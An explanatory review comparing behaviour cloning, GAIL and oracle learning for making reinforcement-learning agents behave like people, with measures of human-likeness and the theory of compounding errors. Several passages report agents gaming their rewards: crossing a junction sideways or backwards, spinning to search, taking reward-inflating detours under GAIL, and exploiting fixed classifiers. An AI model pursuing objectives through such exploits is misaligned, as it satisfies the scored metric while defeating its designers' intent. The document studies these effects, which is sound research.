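# Making reinforcement learning agents human-like by imitation: behaviour cloning, GAIL and oracle learning compared

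## What makes an agent human-like, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happens, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise the score. The method has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and several video games, and engineers now use it for robots and simulated drivers. These agents often succeed in ways that no person would. This matters mainly when people share a game or a road with an agent, because people predict what others will do from what people usually do. Research on human-like agents tries to make them behave more like people, mostly by using human behaviour in training.

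### A car at a junction

Suppose a simulated car has to reach a point on the far side of a busy junction. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the other cars, and the layout of the road. An *action* is something the car can do next, such as braking a little or steering left. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each state. If an oncoming car is forty metres away, the policy might give waiting a probability of 0.7 and going a probability of 0.3.

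The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each action. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The agent gets no instructions on how to cross. It starts out acting more or less at random, and training makes the actions that led to a higher sum more probable.

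A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, stored as states and the actions taken in them. A thousand recordings of people at this junction contain many states in which the car waits behind the line or rolls across in its lane, and almost none in which it stands sideways in the middle. A policy trained on those recordings may still make a few small errors that leave the car sideways, with no example of what to do next. *Distribution shift* is this difference between the states in the training data and the states met in use. A state unlike those in the human recordings is *off-distribution*.

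### What a reward leaves open

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use almost the simplest possible reward for the junction: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They point out that an agent may well learn to earn this reward by driving in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Forward and backward crossings that are equally fast and safe earn the same reward.

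The discounted sum favours reaching the goal quickly. With γ = 0.99, a goal reached at step 40 is worth about 0.67 and a goal reached at step 60 about 0.55, so the agent always gains by taking fewer steps. A human driver wants to arrive on time rather than as soon as possible.

In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) trained agents to collect yellow bananas and avoid blue ones in a 3D arena. They noticed that high-scoring agents kept shaking from side to side and spinning on the spot. Both habits are efficient ways to search for a target, and agents don't tire. The researchers counted a shake for every switch between left and right within a window of eight actions, and a spin for every full turn back to the starting direction. They also had eight people play 80 games. The people almost never spun, and they shook less and scored lower than the agent trained on reward alone.

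*Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a third case, in which an agent controlled a simulated robot hand. It opened a door in 96% of attempts, pressing the handle with the back of the hand while pulling. One viewer commented, "Its wrist performed a weird gesture and opened the door rudely."

Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) built agents to test games at the publisher Electronic Arts. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, they treat skill and style as separate dimensions. Skill is how efficiently an agent completes its task, and style, which they admit is vague, is how it engages with the game. Human players cover only some combinations of the two. A very skilled agent can fall outside that range, for instance by reacting faster than anyone could, and more training on the same reward does not encourage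 it to play more like a human.

### Three aims under one word

"Human-like" covers at least three aims. An agent *looks human* if observers, such as bystanders at a road junction, cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. It *predicts people* if it puts high probability on what a person did in a given state, such as whether a recorded driver waited or went. It *works well with people* if a shared task, such as getting everyone across the junction, goes well when some participants are human.

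An agent can meet one of these criteria and miss another. A policy that agrees with human drivers 95% of the time predicts them well but may still crash in the other 5% of cases. An agent can also be a better partner than a person. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) had two AI agents and a group of human experts each play with partners they did not know, and both agents outscored the experts overall. The experts scored clearly higher than the agents when their partners were other experts, though the groups were small and the margins of error large.

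Any measure of human-likeness assumes a particular population of people, whether or not the researchers name it. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, survey definitions such as being indistinguishable from human players, and observe that a child, a casual player and a professional behave very differently. They cite work on one shooting game in which skill level separated players' patterns more than any other factor. The task also limits what can be measured. In rock-paper-scissors, even random play is legitimate, so a player's moves give no basis for judging how human-like the player is.

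### Comparing an agent with recordings

The most direct test of prediction is to count how often a model's most probable action matches what the person did in states taken from human recordings. Chess has a well-developed version of this test. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their model Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves, up from a previous best of 55.9%, on 884,049 positions from online blitz games. The test excludes the first ten moves of each game, which a model can memorise, and everything after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds, when play gets noisy.

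The maximum possible accuracy here is below 100%, so 57.1% is closer to the limit than it sounds. People in the same position choose differently, and accuracy counts this variation as error. As a result, a less human-like policy can score higher. Suppose that in some recurring state at the junction 60% of drivers go and 40% wait. A policy that always goes matches 60% of the recordings, while one that goes 60% of the time, as the drivers do, matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

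In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) tuned an earlier chess model to 16 twentieth-century champions, then added a short search through possible continuations. Search lowered the model's accuracy in matching the players' moves from 45.5% to 26.3%, but brought the model closer to the players on a second measure. For this measure, they reduced each move to a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid, and compared how often the player's and the model's moves fell in each cell, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with no overlap). The divergence fell from 0.141 to 0.101; two sets of games by the same player differ by 0.046 on average. The researchers warn that search and the reduction to two dimensions may simply have smoothed the model's distribution. Because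 the two measures disagree, it remains unclear which version plays more like the champions.

Move accuracy also tests the model only in states that people reached, one action at a time, so it doesn't measure what happens after the agent's own errors lead it into states unlike those in the human data. *Trajectory* measures let the agent run and compare its whole path with human ones. The simplest is displacement error, the distance between the simulated and recorded cars at each moment, averaged over the run. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, object that a driver usually has several realistic options, so a sensible path can lie far from the recorded one.

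Guo and colleagues use two more forgiving distances. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses two sequences in time until they line up as well as possible, and then adds up the distances that remain, so that a late start costs little. The Wasserstein distance ignores order altogether: it treats the two sets of visited states as heaps of sand and measures the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other. They then rescale each distance d as

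1 − (d_agent − d_human) / (d_random − d_human),

which gives 1 to an agent as close to the recordings as people are to one another and 0 to an agent that acts at random. On the door task, an agent trained on reward alone scored −0.39 for the order of states it visited. It was further from people than random flailing. A high score does not guarantee competence, though. In a hammering task, one agent that assembled its behaviour from short chunks of human movement scored 0.92 for its actions and had a success rate of zero.

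*Distributional realism* asks how probable real human behaviour is under the agent. The standard version comes from the self-driving company Waymo, whose researchers (Montali and colleagues) define a realistic simulator as one that minimises the average of

−log q(what happened next | what came before)

over recorded traffic scenes, where q is the probability the simulator assigns. The simulator receives about one second of real traffic and continues it for eight seconds. It does so 32 times, as *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains, and the evaluator checks where the real continuation falls among the 32. If the recorded driver waited and 20 of the runs wait, the score is good; if none do, it is poor, however smooth the driving. Thirty-two samples cannot pin down the probability of an entire traffic scene, so the evaluator scores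 separate features instead. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, count nine of them, in three groups, from speed and acceleration to behaviour relative to the map.

This score measures realism better than collision rate does, since a car can avoid collisions by staying parked, but it doesn't replace collision rate. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the most realistic model, a pure imitator, scored 0.755 and caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. An agent that had learned mainly by driving among copies of itself scored 0.725 and caused collisions in 0.7% of scenes.

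### Partners and stand-ins

The natural way to test whether an agent works well with people is to have people work with it. In the Hanabi study, Hu and colleagues gave every player a random username and made the agents pause before acting, partly so that their timing would not reveal that they were agents. Such studies are slow and small, so most researchers test agents with a *human proxy* in place of people. The proxy is either a human model (a policy trained to predict what people do) or a replayed human recording.

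In driving, the usual proxy is a replay in which the agent drives one car while every other car follows its recorded path. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) tested agents this way in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, reporting collisions, goals reached and similarity to the recorded drivers. The weakness of this method is that the replayed cars cannot react to the agent. Montali and colleagues note that these cars therefore seem much more aggressive than real drivers, since they never give way. They can also run into the agent from behind, so the 2026 driving study counts collisions that the agent caused separately from all contacts.

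A learned proxy does react, but it is limited by its training data. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) trained Hanabi proxies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player human games. It released only 3,079 games to contestants and kept the proxies behind an online interface to prevent anyone from fitting an agent to them. Predicting human moves is a separate, optional part of the contest, which is consistent with the view that predicting people and cooperating with them are different abilities. All the games come from one website and follow one set of conventions, so an agent that does well has shown that it can play with that community, but it may not play well with newcomers who don't know those conventions.

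### The Navigation Turing Test

Researchers usually measure how human an agent looks by showing judges two videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and making them choose which looks human. Judges who cannot tell the difference are right half the time. The best-known example, *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021), used a commercial 3D video game and a single task, walking an avatar to one of 16 possible places on a large map. Seven people supplied 140 recordings. Two agents learned the task by reinforcement learning, with rewards for approaching and reaching the goal, a penalty for falling off the map and a small penalty for every step. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers about its position and goal, and the "hybrid" agent also saw a coarse depth image.

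Sixty judges, in two groups of 30, each watched ten pairs of videos. Six pairs showed a human and an agent, and four showed the two agents. Judges picked out the human 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% against the symbolic one. Yet when the two agents appeared side by side, judges in both groups more often called the hybrid one human-like (78% in the first group and 62% in the second). The researchers suspect that the videos a judge has just watched affect the next judgement. If so, an agent's score depends partly on which other videos the judges see.

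Human judges are also too slow to consult after every change to an agent, so the team trained six classifiers to replace them. The training used the true labels, human or agent, because human verdicts were too expensive to collect in bulk. The best two classifiers, which used only the avatar's position over time, agreed with the majority of judges on 85% of human–agent pairs, and the worst agreed on 58%. All six did badly on pairs of agents, and some of their rankings were the reverse of the judges'. This is a serious limit because a developer mostly needs to know whether a new version of an agent is more human-like than the previous one.

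An agent has since passed the human version of the test. In *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023), judges' median accuracy was 83% against each of the two old agents and 50% against a new one. The new agent was trained without demonstrations, but it had finer steering and hand-written penalties for jerky camera turns, bumping into walls and dawdling. Judges explained their choices by smoothness, apparent purpose and avoidance of obstacles, so a designer who guesses the right cues can satisfy them. But the walks last about twelve seconds, and convincing a viewer for that long is weak evidence of how well an agent would predict people's behaviour or work with them. Results also depend on the task. In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), 22 evaluators often found no reliable cue when a robot hand twirled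 a pen, and the strongest agents came close to the chance level on that task.

Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers as a reward, since an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. Three other methods use human behaviour during training. Behaviour cloning (BC) uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded human action in each recorded state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) takes its reward from a classifier that separates agent behaviour from human behaviour, but keeps retraining that classifier as the agent improves. Oracle learning lets the agent act and trains it on the actions an oracle recommends in the states the agent reaches. The oracle can be a person but is more often a learned model of people.

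## How does behaviour cloning work, and why do its errors grow?

Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy until it gives the recorded human actions a high probability. The usual quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood,

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where π_θ is the policy, θ stands for the weights of its network, and the sum runs over all N recorded pairs of a state sᵢ and an action aᵢ. Suppose a recorded driver waited at the junction. A policy that gave waiting a probability of 0.7 has a loss of −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 for that moment, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The training program draws a random batch of pairs, computes the loss, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It goes through the recordings many times, and developers usually stop it when the loss on a held-back set of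 recordings no longer falls.

The training data show only what each person did, not what else they might have done. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a driver at a crossroads, who supplies the label "turn right", not an 80% probability of turning right. Minimising the average loss can recover such probabilities if the data include enough drivers in similar states. In the earlier example, where 60% of drivers go and 40% wait, the average loss is lowest, at 0.67, for a policy that goes with probability 0.6. A policy that goes 99% of the time has a loss of 1.85, despite its higher accuracy.

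Behaviour cloning needs only states paired with actions. It doesn't need a reward, a simulator or a person available during training. This makes it the easiest way to use human data, but it also causes most of the method's faults, because nothing in the training shows what happens when the policy itself is in control.

### A van that learned to steer

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces behaviour cloning to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. Later papers usually cite ALVINN as the early example, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988, Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. It did not yet learn from a driver. *ALVINN* reports that the van then followed a 400-metre path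 through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already expected trouble with live training, because a network that saw only accurate driving would have no examples of returning to the centre after a mistake.

A later version learned from a person in about five minutes. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reduced each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and fed it through five hidden units to 30 output units, representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While someone drove at about 4 miles per hour, the program took the latest image as the state and the driver's steering as the right answer. The training target was a small hill of activation around the correct direction rather than a log-likelihood, but the scheme was otherwise the same as modern behaviour cloning.

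The software supplied the missing examples of recovery by shifting and rotating every image in 14 ways, by up to 1.25 metres and 6 degrees, so that the van appeared off-centre or askew. It then calculated the steering that would bring the van back to where the driver had been heading. A long straight stretch near the end of training could also make the network lose its ability to take bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 images and replaced old ones with new ones that had similar steering directions, which preserved the examples of turning. After about 50 rounds, the network could drive for up to half a mile at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The shifted images worked because simple geometry gives the right correction on an empty road, but no such formula gives what a person would do after drifting sideways into a busy junction.

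### How one mistake becomes many

Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the person's, measured in the states that people reached, and let the task last T steps. Assume the worst, that after its first mistake the policy stays lost until the end. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out, the first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and then costs the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all t gives

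expected steps off course = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε.

With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, a policy that never recovers from a mistake spends an average of about 37 steps off course. It has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, and a mistake tends to ruin a large part of the run. A policy that corrected every mistake immediately would spend an average of only εT = 1 step off course. Both policies have the same error rate on the recordings, so a test on held-back recordings would not reveal this difference.

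The gap between a policy that recovers from its errors and one that doesn't widens with the length of the task. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a policy that never recovers loses an average of 4.9 steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. For a policy that recovers at once, the average loss only doubles, from 0.1 steps to 0.2.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that this quadratic growth is the worst that can happen. Write J for the total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

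J(policy) ≤ J(human) + εT².

If the human always acts the same way in the same state, the chance that the policy departs from the human's actions at least once in T steps is at most εT. A run without a departure does exactly as well as the human's, and a run with one does worse by at most T. Multiplying εT by T gives the bound, εT². In the 1% example the bound is 100 steps, well above 37, because it also covers policies whose mistakes bunch at the start. An average error rate of 1% over 100 steps could mean one certain mistake on the first step, which could lose all 100 steps.

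Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do reach quadratic growth, and give the condition for avoiding it. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the human takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uεT, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But ε here has to be the error rate in the states that the *policy* reaches, which cloning neither measures nor reduces. A car that has drifted towards the kerb may be easy to straighten, but only if the policy has learned how. Their algorithm, DAgger, has the expert label those states with the correct actions, and is the basis of oracle learning.

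The same failure appeared in November 2026 in a simulated table game, where each player moves a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports training a small network by behaviour cloning on 80,000 time steps of human play. The loss was the negative log-likelihood plus a term that rewards keeping some randomness and a term that penalises large weights. The clone followed the ball and reacted when it changed direction. But once a collision had pushed the peg somewhere the human players never went, the clone drifted to the wall, where it spent much of its time.

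### Longer tasks are not always harder

Ross and Bagnell's calculation keeps the error rate per step fixed while the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, keep the number of recordings fixed instead, and get a much more favourable answer. Added up over one recording, the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the person's whole sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore fits entire runs. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that the clone's shortfall in total reward is at most of the order of

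R · log|Π| / n,

where R is the most reward a run can earn, n is the number of recordings, and |Π| is the number of different policies that the learner chooses among. T does not appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly, as in the best results for DAgger.

In the earlier example, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 63% over 100 steps to 87% over 200. In this analysis the chance doesn't rise, because a 200-step recording also has twice as many steps that could reveal that a policy is wrong.

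The result depends on three conditions. The set of possible policies must include the expert's own, which is doubtful for human experts, since a recorded driver may have reacted to something the sensors missed. The same policy must be used at every time step, because learning a separate policy for each step makes the growth quadratic again. The expert must also be deterministic. For experts whose actions vary in the same situation, as people's do, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, though growth is linear under a condition similar to easy recovery from mistakes.

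They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with tasks of different lengths, and the clone's shortfall did not grow with length. The expert in both was an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so the tests show little about cloning from human recordings. They also prove that without further assumptions, being able to question the expert gives no advantage over log-loss cloning. They accept that clones can be unstable in practice, but think the assumptions common in the theory are too coarse to explain why.

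### When actions are continuous

The argument so far relies on counting mistakes, which works for key presses and chess moves. But a driver turns the wheel by some angle, and no network reproduces that angle exactly, so even an excellent clone would be counted as wrong at every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) instead measure how far the clone strays. They prove that its error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grows by 10% at every step becomes nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, or almost 14 metres.

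This happens even in stable systems, where disturbances die away quickly both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. The proof uses two possible worlds, with different physics and experts, that the learner has too little data to tell apart. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both worlds but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well must therefore be unstable in one of them, where its small errors multiply. In a simulation of such a system, an ordinary cloned policy ended up further from the expert's path than a controller that did nothing.

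More elaborate policies can avoid this result. With *action chunking*, the policy predicts a block of actions and carries them out without checking the state in between, so an error can't influence the next decision until the block is over. A *diffusion policy* starts with random noise and removes it in stages to produce an action. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than the ordinary clone, and using blocks of four or eight actions improved it further.

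Better data can also limit these errors. If the recordings cover a wide enough band of states around the expert's usual path, ordinary cloning works, even where the physics would be unstable without the expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and deliberately varied data collection. Pomerleau's shifted road images served much the same purpose as such varied data.

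These theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate as given and assume nothing about whether the clone can recover from mistakes. Foster and colleagues derive the error from the number of recordings, for a learner that can represent the expert and match it exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues drop the exact match and let the unknown physics enlarge small deviations. Their result also describes the worst case. In Foster and colleagues' experiment with a walking robot, which also had continuous actions, the clone did not get worse on longer walks.

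### Averaging over different people

The theorems about cloning concern a single expert, but recordings of human behaviour usually come from many people, who do different things in the same state. Suppose half of all drivers pass a parked van by steering 20 degrees to the left and half by steering 20 degrees to the right. A network that outputs one angle and minimises the squared error will learn the average, 0 degrees, and drive into the van. Pomerleau saw a related problem at forks in the road, where ALVINN could favour both branches at once and the steering swung back and forth between them.

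The log loss avoids the average if the policy can represent both choices, which takes care when an action has several parts. Suppose half the players in some state press the left key and half press the right. A network that predicts each key independently will press both keys a quarter of the time and neither key a quarter of the time, although no player did either. The game-playing model in *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green et al., 2025) picks the parts of an action one after another, each depending on those already chosen, so it can learn that players press only one of the two keys.

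Mixing can also happen over time. Suppose an oncoming car has stopped at the junction and may be giving way. Of 100 drivers, 60 go at once, and 40 wait five seconds until the other car moves off. At ten recorded moments per second, the data contain 60 moments of going and 2,000 of waiting, all in what looks like the same state. A policy that receives only the current state learns to go with a probability of about 3% at each moment. It goes at once in 3% of runs instead of 60%, and waits the full five seconds in 23% instead of 40%. In the other runs it sets off partway through the five seconds, which none of the drivers did.

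A policy that received its own recent actions as input could detect whether it had already been waiting, and could keep waiting as a patient driver would. This is one reason to give a clone some history, but adding history also creates a problem.

### Copying false cues

If a driver's actions are recorded 20 times per second, two seconds of braking produce 40 samples. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts all of them correctly except the first. It predicts the recordings very well, but it will never start to brake when it drives.

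De Haan and colleagues call this kind of fault *causal misidentification*, meaning that the policy relies on something that accompanies the action but doesn't cause it. Their example is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the light learns to brake when it is on. The light and the braking always occur together in the recordings, so a test on held-back recordings doesn't reveal the fault. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light doesn't start braking.

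They tested the idea in standard control tasks and Atari games by also showing the policy the previous action. This extra information made the clones perform worse. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted held-back recordings better than the ordinary clone but scored lower when it played. They also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game, where a clone that saw the car's past path predicted the recordings better than one that didn't, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and covered about half the distance.

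False cues can also come from the current observation alone. ALVINN once learned to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in the direction it had trained in, but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on the left. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that they mostly tracked the ditch.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off, and then find the right subset, either by running the candidates and comparing their rewards or by asking an expert about states where the candidates disagree. Both options require more than fixed recordings. Practice in the environment doesn't remove the problem by itself either. In tests for *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), GAIL, which learns through such practice, also failed when the previous action was visible as a distraction.

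Researchers disagree about whether more data stops a policy from copying its inputs. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this problem a persistent hazard of imitation learning. A typical case is a driving policy that sees its own speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Each variant of the problem has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another variant. The paper argues that when copying an input exactly reproduces part of the target, copying is the correct solution to the training problem, so no amount of data will remove it.

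Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They first built a toy version of the brake-light problem, in which the policy sees whether there is an obstacle and whether it braked a moment ago. Networks with at least one non-linear layer learned to respond to the obstacle, and deeper ones learned faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have solved the problem.

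For their large game-playing models, they replaced half of the video frames with frames from other scenes of the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and measured how much the predicted action changed. The change was larger for bigger models and bigger datasets, except with the smallest amount of data. This shows that the larger models depend more on the picture, but it doesn't show whether they depend on the right part of it.

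The two positions are compatible. In the toy problem the light is an imperfect cue because it is off when an obstacle first appears and still on just after the obstacle has gone. More data includes more of these moments, and each one is evidence against the false rule. More data will not help if the recordings contain no such moments.

### What more data buys

The 2025 *Pixels to Play* model played simple 3D games from the screen alone, at about the level of a novice. It learned partly from labelled recordings and partly from public videos, for which a second model predicted the key presses from the frames before and after. To test whether the videos helped, the team trained one version on a tenth of the labelled data and another on the same tenth plus the machine-labelled videos.

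The team compared the versions by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average log loss, which is 1 for perfect prediction. The added video lowered it from 1.40 to 1.08, so the typical probability given to the player's actual input rose from roughly 71% to 93%. However, an earlier version had also looked good on recordings but played badly, because it copied its previous actions. Its play improved only when the team hid those actions from it.

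The 2026 successor learned from more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players in over 40 games, or about 600 million image-action pairs. More data and a separate network for choosing the keys allowed Yue and colleagues to give the model its past actions as input again. They found that this made its play look more human, because it held keys down over many frames as people do.

They also trained four sizes of model, from 150 million to 1.2 billion weights, on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours. For the largest, the loss on unseen recordings closely followed

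L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336,

where D is the number of training frames and L is the perplexity of the key presses. The first term is the part of the loss that more data would not remove. The second term shrinks slowly: halving it takes about 19 times as much data.

There is less evidence on actual play, and it compares model sizes, not amounts of data. In a simple hovercraft race, the smallest model took 41.1 seconds per lap and the largest took 36.8, and the largest was also more consistent. In a simple shooting game, the smallest scored 25.3 and the largest 26.6, but this difference was well within the variation between runs. Evaluators who did not know which model they were watching counted faults such as hitting walls, standing idle and moving in loops, and the larger models did better. The team describes its best model as competitive with human players across a variety of 3D games,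 but these ratings compared the models only with one another.

A model with a low average loss can still make a decisive error. In one level of the shooter Quake, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. The models often missed one, because walking past a button differs from the recorded behaviour in only a few frames, which adds very little to the loss. A written instruction to press the red button raised the success rate substantially.

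Image differences that no player would notice also changed the model's predictions so much that it played poorly despite good results in training. The training videos were compressed and the live game images were not, and two programs shrank the images in slightly different ways. The team fixed this by matching the programs and adding random distortions to the training images.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest dataset, 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Its model, trained by behaviour cloning, can handle combat in 3D action games, among other things. The project could use public videos because some players show an overlay of their gamepad on the screen, and software can read their inputs from it.

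More recordings do not always improve the result, though. For the table game, *KlaskTron-IL* also reports on clones trained on between 80,000 and 5 million steps of computer-generated play. The clone with the most data visibly imitated better, touching the ball more and moving in a livelier way, but the average score stayed flat across the range, slightly below the expert's. This is probably because more hours of competent play add few examples of getting out of trouble. Yue and colleagues collected such examples separately. A person watched the model play, took over when it got stuck, and handed back control once it had recovered. These corrections made up less than 1% of their labelled data.

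## How does GAIL turn recordings of people into a reward?

Unlike behaviour cloning, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets the policy act during training and rewards it for behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the recordings. For example, a car that has drifted towards the kerb receives little reward until it returns to states that human drivers visit, so it can learn by trial and error to steer back, even if no recording shows anyone doing so.

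### Matching where people go

GAIL grew out of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour instead of starting with one. It looks for a reward under which the recorded people do better than any other policy would, then trains an agent on that reward. As Ho and Ermon explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), such a reward ranks whole runs, not single actions, so errors do not compound as they do in behaviour cloning. However, many of these algorithms take a lot of computation because they need a full round of reinforcement learning to test each candidate reward.

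Ho and Ermon found a shortcut through the *occupancy measure*, which describes how often a policy visits each pair of a state and an action:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where the sum runs over all time steps t. Suppose the car is at the line at step 10 in half of all runs, and at no other time. If the policy then goes with probability 0.6 and γ is 0.99, the pair "at the line, go" has an occupancy of 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 0.27. Multiplying all the values by 1 − γ turns them into visit rates that add up to 1.

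Among policies that depend only on the current state, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Ho and Ermon proved that if inverse reinforcement learning allows any reward, an agent trained on the reward it finds ends up with the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A learner can therefore skip the search for a reward and match that occupancy measure directly.

Exact matching is no use in practice because even a thousand recordings of a junction leave out most of the states that could occur, and the agent would have to avoid all of them merely because they weren't recorded. GAIL instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's visits and the demonstrators'. It estimates this divergence with a neural network, which tends to give similar outputs for similar states.

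### The training loop

That network is the discriminator. Its output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the agent and not from a person. The policy minimises, and the discriminator maximises,

E_agent[ln D(s, a)] + E_people[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

The first two terms are high when D is close to 1 for the agent's pairs and close to 0 for people's. H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ sets its weight. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks.

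In each round, the current policy acts in a simulator, and the program stores the state-action pairs it visits. The program then trains the discriminator to separate these pairs from the recorded ones, gives each of the agent's pairs a reward of −ln D, and updates the policy by reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon limited how far the policy could change in one round because the estimated gradients are noisy. The loop uses no reward from the task itself and needs nothing from people beyond the original recordings.

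For any pair, the best possible discriminator outputs the agent's visit rate divided by the sum of the agent's and people's visit rates. Suppose the agent waits behind the line at a rate of 0.02 and people do so at 0.08. Then D = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2, and the reward is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6. If the agent also stops in the middle of the junction at a rate of 0.02, while people do so at 0.005, D = 0.8 and the reward is only about 0.2. The agent therefore learns to wait behind the line more often and to stop in the middle less often.

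As the agent's rate of waiting rises to 0.08, D rises to 0.5 and the reward falls to about 0.69. Once all the rates match, every pair earns this same reward. The discriminator has to keep learning because, if D stayed at 0.2, waiting would still earn 1.6 however often the agent did it, and the agent might wait far more than any person.

In many later papers, D is the probability that a pair came from a person, so the same reward becomes −ln(1 − D).

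### Why an always-positive reward favours long episodes

Because D is always below 1, −ln D is positive, so every extra step adds to the total reward until the episode ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows with a three-state example that an agent can gain by taking a detour. At the junction, if people drive up to the line and then cross, the agent could drive up, roll back, drive up again and then cross.

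Half of people's moves are approaches and half are crossings. Of the agent's moves, half are approaches, a quarter are crossings and a quarter are rolling back. The best discriminator gives D = 1/2 for approaching, 1/3 for crossing and 1 for rolling back, which means rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the human route is worth

0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78,

and the detour is worth

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44.

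A reward that is always negative, such as ln(1 − D), has the opposite fault. It encourages the agent to end the episode early, which for a car could mean crashing. Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to treat the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays for ever. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it from the recordings, as it does for any other state.

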